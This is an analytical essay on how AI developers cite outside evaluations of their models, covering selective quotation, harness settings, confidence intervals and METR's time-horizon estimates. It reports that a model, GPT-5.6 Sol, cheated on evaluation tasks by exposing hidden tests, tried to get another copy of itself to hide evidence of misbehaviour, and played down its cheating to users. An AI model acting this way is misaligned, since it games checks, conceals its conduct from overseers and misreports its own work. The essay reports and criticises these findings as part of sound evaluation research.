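# How AI developers quote outside evaluations of their models

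## Outside evaluations and how their results reach the public

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish test results with almost every model they release. Outsiders wrote many of those tests and also ran some of them. A third-party evaluation is a test or review of an AI system that someone other than its developer designed or ran. Developers cite these evaluations in technical reports, product announcements and marketing. The citation is nearly always shorter than the evaluation, and what the developer leaves out can change what readers conclude. Selective citation is the practice of citing an evaluation with omissions that materially change that conclusion.

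Readers rely on outside results partly because a good score helps the developer sell its model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, argues in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that a tester without a conflict of interest is also better placed to choose which risks to examine. The institute thinks the science is too young for outside testers to certify a model as safe.

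The other reason is that most readers cannot check a developer's figure. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra under twelve different settings on a single benchmark. The costs listed in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* add up to about $358,500. Professional testers also have trouble. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they sometimes get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and they often share one connection with a usage cap, which they hit before a large test can finish. Repeating someone else's test exactly requires a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, concedes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that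 this is often hard to achieve.

### System cards and launch posts

Most citations of outside evaluations appear in one of two kinds of document. The first is the system card (some developers call it a model card or model report), which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the system card as a detailed report of the company's work to understand and reduce the model's risks. Developers can revise a card after release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, and by the end of that month its change log had six entries, one of them a correction to health scores from a misconfigured test.

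A launch post is the public announcement of a new model, usually a web page with a table or chart of scores. Far more people read it than read the card. OpenAI's post *GPT-6 Astra* is typical. It opens with the strongest claims, followed by praise from customers and the price, and has forty rows of scores with footnotes towards the bottom.

### Five kinds of outside evidence

The rows in such a table can come from quite different kinds of work, so readers need to know who ran each test.

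Developers often run third-party benchmarks themselves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and anyone can run it once its makers publish it. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is a set of graduate-level science questions that academic researchers wrote. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.0% on it, and notes that it ran its own models in its research environment or through its API (the interface that software developers use) and took the best score at any level of reasoning effort. So OpenAI produced the result and chose the settings and which run to report. A list of familiar benchmark names can easily give the impression that third parties produced the results, even when the developer did.

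A leaderboard is a standing public ranking. Its operator sets the rules and often runs the models too, as ARC Prize did with Astra. On its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize labels each result for the newest test with the software setup used. Some other operators accept scores that entrants produced themselves, so a place on a leaderboard does not by itself show who ran the test.

In an independent rerun, someone outside the company tests the released model again on their own equipment. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs the same tests on the major models and combines the scores into its Intelligence Index. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 61 on the index, level with the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI had included this unflattering result in its own launch post.

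Developers can invite outsiders to evaluate a model before its public release. METR, a nonprofit research group, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, this way. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without some of its safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR ran the tests itself and wrote the report, which OpenAI's legal and communications staff had the right to review (METR, 2026).

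Finally, an outsider can review the developer's risk report without running the model. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "holistic review" for checking whether a developer's evidence supports its safety conclusions. In a similar exercise, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares one Anthropic system card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how far a reader could verify them. All the test results in such a review still come from the developer. A favourable review means that the developer's reasoning is sound given those results, which is useful to know but weaker evidence than a second measurement.

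### The evaluators that recur

A few organisations supply much of what developers cite. METR measures how much models can do on their own. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free usage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded and tests models before release by agreement with developers. Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden aims in models, and depends on developers for early access. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum, Astra's system card includes findings from both Apollo and AISI. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress. It built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. LMArena, a venture-backed company that began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models by the votes of visitors who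 compare two anonymous answers.

Outside evaluations are not always fully independent of developers. Huo (2026) found open questions about both the science and the field's independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with evaluators. METR marks twelve of the fifteen evaluation reports on its own list "Partnership". It produced the other three with no company involvement, and all three concern Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

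### Reading a result

A score is usually a count turned into a percentage. AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", small simulated company networks that the model has to break into. AISI reported that in one round, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range named The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Writing these results as 60% and 30% makes the first model look twice as good and omits the fact that each model had only 10 attempts.

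Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, and a confidence interval shows how rough. A 95% interval is a range around the score, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeats of the experiment. By one standard formula (the Wilson interval), 6 successes in 10 give a range from 31% to 83%, and 3 in 10 give a range from 11% to 60%. These ranges overlap widely, so the counts alone don't establish which model is better at this task. With 60 successes in 100, the range would shrink to between 50% and 69%. METR's headline figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was a 50% time horizon (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time) of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Quoting only the 11.3 hours leaves out this eightfold range, and METR did not consider even the range a robust measurement,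 because the model had cheated on some of the tasks.

A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved version of a model. Developers keep training after they save one, and the product name may stay the same. The Mythos Preview snapshot that succeeded 6 times in 10 was newer than the one AISI had tested for *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It also completed a range named Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

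The harness is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory during a test, and it can affect the result as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that ARC Prize ran on Astra, consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at them, OpenAI's staff found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to start afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it passed 175,000 characters. They changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

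Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to see where it fails. AISI has experts do this by hand, which gives a deep view of a narrow area. They usually try each scenario only once, so the finding is often a description without a rate. Automated attacks produce numbers. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

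### From raw runs to a headline

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is a useful example because the evaluator, ARC Prize, published its full table. ARC Prize ran the model on games it keeps private, at six levels of reasoning effort and under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for preserving hidden reasoning and compressing long histories, much as OpenAI's experiment with Sol did.

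| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The summary of ARC Prize's report gives only two of these twelve scores, the best under each harness, and names the harness for both. The table further down shows how the scores varied with effort. The foundation also cautioned that the games have a narrow, closed format, and said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

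A reader might look next at the system card. OpenAI opens the Astra card with a seven-point safety overview that does not mention ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning ability. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows more clearly how detail from an outside evaluation can be lost at this stage. Anthropic judges the risk from automated AI research to be low, and its summary gives METR's work one sentence, saying that external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That may well be accurate, but the sentence omits what METR tested and how sure METR was.

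OpenAI's launch post reports only one of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. The 99.9% appears in the opening paragraph, and ARC-AGI-3 is among the first charts. A table further down compares the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in a footnote that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". Neither the table nor that footnote includes Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness or mentions that Sol's 7.8% came from that harness. OpenAI has a reasonable case for reporting the 99.9%, since its products use the same settings and any customer can switch them on. But that doesn't justify the comparison with 7.8%, because Sol's score also rose a good deal when OpenAI gave it the same settings. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump.

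The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning a harness. It also warned readers that all the numbers came from OpenAI and that nobody had independently reproduced them, although ARC Prize had run this test itself. Another article on the same site, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, correctly called the benchmark "independently run" but summarized the result as "human parity". ARC Prize's finding was narrower than that. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The Next Web later explained the difference between the harnesses and acknowledged that its launch coverage had left it out.

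All of this was avoidable. On launch day, the trade magazine *R&D World* published a story by Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, and attributed the higher score to a custom adapter in the rest of the headline.

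## What makes a quotation selective

How much a quotation leaves out is a poor guide to whether it misleads. The *R&D World* headline left out nearly all of ARC Prize's table but still gave readers roughly the right idea of what Astra had done. OpenAI's launch post had far more room and made a more misleading comparison.

A better test is to compare what two readers would conclude about the claim the developer uses the quotation to support. One reader sees only the quotation as the developer presents it, with any captions and footnotes. The other reads the evaluator's whole report. The quotation is selective if their conclusions would differ materially. A difference is material when it could change a decision that rests on the claim, such as which model a company buys or whether a regulator looks into a risk.

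Whether a quotation is selective depends on the claim it is used to support. Quoting Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 is fair as a report of how the model performs with OpenAI's own settings, but selective as a measure of its gain over GPT-5.6 Sol.

Medical researchers have run an experiment similar to this test. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) took thirty news stories that made a drug look more effective or safer than the underlying study had shown. They rewrote each story without the spin and randomly assigned 900 people, mostly patients, to read one version of one story. The readers then rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to help patients. Average ratings ran from 7.2 to 7.6 for the original stories, depending on the type of study, and from 4.9 to 5.8 for the rewritten ones. The researchers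 also added warnings to the rewritten stories, for instance that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients, so the warnings may explain some of the gap.

Expertise seems to protect readers only partly against spin. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, describes an earlier trial in which cancer researchers read abstracts with or without spin. They rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial when the abstract had spin (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Buyers of AI models may read differently from these researchers.

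### What has to survive

In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) accepts that public safety documents have to condense information, but asks that readers still be able to see which system the developer tested and under what conditions, what it compared the result with, and how much uncertainty remains. When the developer is quoting someone else's work, readers should also be able to see the evaluator's own conclusion.

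To identify the system tested, a quotation needs to give its version and safeguards as well as the product name. A low attack success rate may be due to the filters around a model rather than the model itself, and Samadi warns that a reader who sees only the rate with safeguards on may credit the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoids this by giving rates with and without safeguards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks whether the results came from a different version than the one released.

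Comparisons easily lose their meaning. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, criticises model reports that claim a score "above human average" without saying which humans they mean. On GPQA Diamond, PhD experts get 65% and skilled non-experts get 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, so a model that scores 50% is above or below the human average depending on the group. Comparisons between models have a similar weakness because developers often copy their rivals' scores from elsewhere. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined forty technical reports on models with downloadable weights and found that twenty-two took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while only eight reran the other models under a single setup.

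Test conditions can change a score by as much as the lead a developer advertises. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Chan gives an example from OpenAI's 2024 launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after prompting the model to reason step by step. The rival scores beside it, including 86.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, came from runs without that prompting. Without it, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cuts its lead over Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

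The interval printed beside a score may cover only part of the uncertainty. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours by counting as failures all attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. A developer that quoted "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would include the interval but omit the larger uncertainty, which is about how to treat the cheating.

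METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared. Someone who read only that the measurement had failed would wrongly think METR had no view on the risk.

### Fabrication, error and training to the test

Selective citation is easy to confuse with other faults. Fabrication is the easiest to distinguish, because a made-up score appears nowhere in the evaluator's report. Chan wrote in July 2024 that outright fraud was rare and that specific claims about benchmark scores were "almost always correct". In Chan's view, the misleading part was usually the headline claim that companies based on those scores.

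Honest error is harder for outsiders to distinguish from selective quotation. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it states falsehoods as fact) on an internal test as 4.2%. A few hours later the figure was 2%, and by the next evening it was 4.2% again. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found changes in both directions. Some made Astra look better against its rivals, while the score for Claude Fable 5.1 on a health benchmark rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate. Changes in both directions, some of them soon reversed, look more like the result of a rushed launch than a deliberate attempt to mislead.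 A steady drift in OpenAI's favour would be harder to explain by haste.

Academics also often misquote each other. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations in medical writing. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong, usually meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. A single misquotation by an AI developer is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

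Training to the test can inflate a score before anyone quotes it. If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, a high score can reflect memory rather than skill. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, calls this data contamination and mentions models whose scores dropped sharply on programming problems published after their release or training cutoff. Someone who reads only the developer's quotation and someone who reads the evaluator's full report may both be misled, because the report contains the same inflated score. This may be a worse problem than selective citation, but quoting the report more fully would not fix it.

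The two-reader test does not depend on the developer's intent either. Boutron and colleagues likewise defined spin "regardless of motive". A missing caveat has the same effect on readers whether someone cut it on purpose or forgot it. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, for example, it compared the model with scores that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier, and added a footnote saying that Microsoft researchers had reported higher ones. Chan considers this reasonable. Yet many people concluded that Opus was significantly better than the GPT-4 then available, although the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat it on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested.

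A definition of selective quotation that required intent to mislead would leave most cases undecided, because outsiders rarely see the drafts and emails that would reveal the developer's intent. Intent still matters for how much to blame the developer and how far to trust it next time.

### Do developers inflate the scores they publish?

If developers routinely exaggerated their scores, independent reruns would tend to produce lower ones. Epoch AI checked this for GPQA Diamond. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself, and compared the published score with its own.

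| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by its standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance. For GPT-5, that is 1.2 divided by 2.2, or about 0.55. Epoch would have counted a value beyond 1.96 in either direction as a significant discrepancy, but no model's value went beyond 1.0. It concluded that most published scores align closely with its own and that systematic over-estimation is probably rare.

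With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, Epoch's method would flag a developer's score only if it were overstated by roughly four to six points. Those errors seem to come mostly from the small number of questions (198), and the developers used the same questions, so the comparison is probably less noisy than Epoch assumed. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's. Without Mistral's, which came from a third party, the published scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's. The data are therefore consistent with slight inflation, perhaps from a favourable setting or a lucky run, but they rule out large and routine inflation of this score.

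Epoch AI has found a bigger gap outside this sample. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch got an average of 55% over sixteen runs, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings, but could not identify which ones because testers often don't publish their prompts. This explanation is plausible, since Epoch's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports averages from 74% to 80% for a single model under different prompts and randomness settings, though with so few questions that spread could be due to chance.

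The figures also agree for Astra, a much newer model. OpenAI reported 96.0%, and Artificial Analysis measured 96.1% and 96.3% at two high effort settings. But a developer has little room to exaggerate when scores are this close to the maximum.

Other benchmarks may look worse than GPQA. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by a fellow on an AI safety research programme, compared 194 matched pairs of self-reported and independent scores. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.51 to 6.55. However, SPAR's *How We Built This* describes an audit that found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. It also calls a gap of 0.2 points "typical" of the average, which contradicts the 5.0 figure. Some of the gap could also come from developers using their best settings while outsiders used standard ones.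 Even so, Epoch's finding for GPQA can't be assumed to hold for other benchmarks.

Neither comparison can detect whether a developer published scores selectively. If a developer runs twenty benchmarks and publishes only the eight on which it beats its rivals, all eight scores could be reproduced exactly and readers would still get too favorable a picture. In Epoch's own sample, Mistral had not published a GPQA result for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Mistral may have had an innocent reason for not publishing a result, but Epoch's method can't establish whether it did.

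### Hard cases

A launch post has to include any detail that would change a reader's conclusion, even if its headline number is correct and it links to the evaluator's full report. The link helps readers who want to check and makes it hard to accuse the developer of concealment, but it doesn't help readers who don't click. A caption beside the number can also fall short. OpenAI's caption for the GPT-4o scores mentioned the step-by-step prompting, but according to Chan it obscured the fact that the other models were tested without it.

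A case is harder to judge when the developer reports an adverse result on page 150 of a system card but leaves it out of the launch post. The developer deserves credit for disclosing the result. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, for example, praises OpenAI for describing the model's misbehaviour in its own system card. Whether the launch post is selective depends on its claims. If the post calls the model safer than its predecessor, and page 150 contains an outside finding that it is more dangerous in some important respect, the post is selective. If the post covers only price and coding ability, it makes no safety claim for the finding to contradict. One might still think the post should have mentioned the finding, but that is a complaint about disclosure rather than quotation.

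An evaluator's approval of a summary is good evidence that the summary is fair, since nobody knows the findings better, but an approved summary can still mislead readers. Evaluators have their own reasons to be accommodating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the organization's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise. An evaluator in that position might approve a summary that softens its findings.

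The same test applies to rivals and critics who quote bad results. A campaigner who cited METR's 270 hours as proof of a sudden leap in ability would be quoting selectively. Academic papers often do something similar in their abstracts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, estimated that 52.5% of abstracts make claims about a whole class of systems, such as "LLMs fail at this task", when the researchers had tested particular models in particular ways. Only 21.2% of the papers on models with a reasoning mode disclosed which mode the researchers had used.

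### The objection that every summary selects

A quotation is selective if it leaves out something that would change the reader's answer. All summaries leave things out, but most omissions don't have that effect. Forlini's rounding of Astra's 62.7% to 63% doesn't change the answer, for example, while leaving out the harness does.

Baethge and Jergas make a similar distinction between minor and major errors. One paper in their field made a minor error when it wrote of "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Other authors made a major error when they backed firm claims about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome with citations to sources that never mentioned the condition.

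It will sometimes be hard to judge whether a quotation is selective. In its system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model's persuasive ability as "medium" risk. Samadi points out that, according to the card, text only "marginally" crossed the threshold and voice stayed in the low category. A news story that repeated only "medium" would be accurate, and whether it misled readers would depend on how much they cared whether the model was just over the threshold or well over it.

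Reasonable people will disagree about a case like that. In medicine, independent checkers agree fairly well on quotation errors. Seven of the studies in Baethge and Jergas's review measured this agreement, and the average was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement about what a reader would conclude from an omission would probably be lower, because that is harder to judge than whether a source supports a claim, which is what those checkers had to decide.

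## Caveats dropped from evaluators' findings

A caveat is an evaluator's statement about the limits of a result, such as its uncertainty, its scope or the conditions of the test. METR attaches many caveats to its evaluations, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have described METR's work in their own words, so readers can compare the accounts to see which caveats the developers kept.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

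METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is based on how long tasks take skilled people. The technology news site eWEEK (2026) noted that it does not measure how long a model can keep running.

To estimate the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR had it attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software. They ranged from very short exercises to research problems that take a person a day. METR knew roughly how long each one takes, in most cases because human contractors had done it. It then fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards certain failure on the longest, and found the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve can be written as

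p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% horizon, h, was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR put the 80% horizon at about 30 minutes, so the model failed roughly one in five half-hour tasks. These two points imply a β of about 0.8 and a success rate of around 30% on tasks that take a person eight hours. The claim that this model "can do" tasks of nearly three hours omits the caveat that it fails half of them.

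The 95% interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes. Much of that width comes from the choice of tasks. METR estimates the interval by drawing random samples from its own task set and recalculating the horizon each time. Every model faces the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise all of their horizons together. The modest gain over GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, is therefore more certain than the two wide, overlapping intervals suggest. The width of the interval weakens the claim that a model can do nearly three hours of work much more than it weakens the claim that the model is somewhat better than the last one.

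METR also checked how much its choices affected the estimate. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the estimate to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and doing both would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR judged that none of these changes affected its conclusion about risk. For this model, a reader who saw only "2 hours 42 minutes (75 to 350 minutes)" would not have been badly misled.

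### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Seven months later, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was counted. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It ran Sol on a newer version of its task suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness, ReAct. In one task, Sol put code in its interim submissions to expose the hidden tests that would determine its score. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. Whether such attempts counted as failures or successes changed Sol's horizon by a factor of at least 24, compared with about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

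Someone who read only the 11.3 hours, which METR got by counting cheating as failure, would conclude that Sol can manage rather more than a day's work. That would look like steady progress. It is about four times the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or a doubling every three and a half months, and METR had earlier found a recent doubling time of about four months. (The two models sat different versions of the test, so the comparison is rough.)

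When METR discarded the cheating attempts, its estimate was 71 hours, or nearly two working weeks. The upper end of the interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the data hardly constrain the estimate. METR explained that discarding those attempts left it with no results for several of its most informative long tasks.

The highest estimate, more than 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), counts the attempts as successes. Quoted alone, it would suggest a hundredfold jump in seven months and a sharp break from the trend. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had projected that OpenAI's models would probably stay below 20 hours for the next six months, and wrote that even 20 hours fell short of what its catastrophic scenarios required. Sol's 11.3-hour estimate is below 20 hours, though its interval extends to 40. The other two estimates are far above 20. METR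 considered none of the three "a robust measurement", but a developer could have quoted 11.3 hours to reassure people, or a critic 270 hours to alarm them.

The press mostly passed on METR's caveats. eWEEK gave all three estimates and added that the evaluation did not establish that Sol could reliably do 270 hours of human work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave the lowest and highest estimates and METR's warning about both, but it called Sol's cheating rate the highest ever recorded among publicly tested models. METR's claim covered only the public models it had evaluated on one harness. R&D World wrote that METR could not produce a number, but METR had produced three and trusted none of them. Both errors made Sol look a little worse than METR had found it, so commercial interest is not the only reason caveats disappear.

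### OpenAI's summary beside METR's report

OpenAI describes the evaluation in one paragraph on page 66 of its system card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI first links to METR's full report and labels what follows as its own summary.

| | METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | None |
| 95% interval | 5 to 40 hours; 13 to 11,400 hours; none for the highest figure | None |
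| Conditions | Result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating; prompts and task wording may affect how much the model cheats | Result depends heavily on how cheating is detected and treated |
| Amount of cheating | More than any public model METR had tested on this harness | "Unusually high" |
| Reliability | Not robust | Not robust |
| Conclusion | Not significantly beyond the state of the art; would not enable fully automated AI research; below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | Would not enable fully automated AI research |
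| Basis for the conclusion | Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend | Other evaluation results and incident reports from OpenAI |
| Reservations about the evaluation itself | Not formal oversight that the public can rely on; testing before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade monitoring | None |

This summary is faithful on the main point. OpenAI kept the most important caveat, that the measurement had failed, and did not pick a convenient figure. It also disclosed that METR had relied on information from OpenAI. Readers of either the paragraph or the full report would learn that nobody had a good estimate of Sol's time horizon and that METR nonetheless did not expect the model to automate AI research.

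OpenAI and METR might disagree about why Sol cheated. In its summary of METR's report, OpenAI suggests that the behaviour may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. The words "we believe" mark this as OpenAI's view, but a hurried reader could easily take it for METR's. Persistence is a plausible reason for a model to exploit a bug when it gets stuck, but it is a weaker explanation for concealment, which METR also described. In some of the incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI left concealment out of this summary, though it reported elsewhere in the card that Sol often played down its cheating when it described its work to users.

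The two readers might also disagree about how much protection METR's involvement gives them. METR wrote in a footnote that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", partly because OpenAI had a legal right to block some of METR's conclusions. OpenAI's paragraph doesn't convey this warning or mention the legal right.

Not all of the omissions favoured OpenAI. METR found it reassuring that the company had caught and reported Sol's misbehaviour, and praised it for not training the model's written reasoning to look good, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI left out this praise and METR's view that Sol was below the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy. A company trimming the report purely to its advantage would probably have kept both.

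Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI gives outside results in more detail. For AISI's hacking tests, it reports a score of 95.0%, give or take 9.8 points, on expert challenges and repeats AISI's warning that the simulated networks were simpler and smaller than real ones. It also passes on AISI's advice to treat some comparisons with older models cautiously, because AISI could read all of Sol's reasoning but not theirs. One reason the METR paragraph has less detail may be that METR had not endorsed any figure for OpenAI to quote.

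### Anthropic and "consistent with"

Anthropic used a different arrangement for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which Anthropic printed in the system card. Shorter statements, which more people read, can still omit the caveats.

| | METR's agreed text | Executive summary of the card | Opening of the launch post |
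|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Was AI already dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, or would Opus 5.5 make it do so? | Can Opus 5.5 substitute for research staff, and has AI doubled the pace of development? | None stated |
| Access | Ten business days through the API, with five tasks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's policy thresholds | METR did not set out to check them | External findings "consistent with this determination" | Not mentioned |
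| Alignment | Not assessed | No claim about METR | Anthropic's own alignment results follow directly |

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the company's pace due to AI. It adds that external testing agreed. The passage is about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities, so a reader could suppose that an outsider had checked the model against that policy. METR had written that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". On whether AI is speeding up research, the two accounts overlap, and Anthropic's sentence is a fair but very compressed report.

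Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), includes no outside findings in its opening. It says that outside evaluators, including METR, tested the model before release. The next sentence reports that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's own alignment audit. Both sentences are true, but together they could give the impression that METR had examined the model's alignment, which METR had expressly not done.

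Anthropic has repeatedly used the weak phrase "consistent with". In June, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 remained well below the level of the company's human engineers and that METR's testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It thought the model was probably unable to automate weeks-long research projects fully and reliably, partly because it had seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and focus on the wrong measures of success. These observations partly support Anthropic's view, but a test that cannot find a model's limit is also consistent with the model being considerably more capable than Anthropic said. If Anthropic had written that METR "could not set an upper limit but thought full automation unlikely", readers would have known how much support METR's testing gave.

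Rounding an estimate and omitting its interval can be harmless. In a study of how long its coding agent works without interruption, Anthropic cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a human "nearly 5 hours", according to the passage that Ftrain reproduced. METR's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Anthropic contrasted the figure with the length of its agent's turns, 99.9% of which lasted no more than about 42 minutes. Even the bottom of METR's interval is well above 42 minutes, so including the interval would not have changed the contrast. Anthropic also explained that METR had tested the model in an idealised setting without human interaction or real consequences. Without that caveat, a reader might have thought the two figures measured the same thing.

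### What goes missing with each kind of caveat

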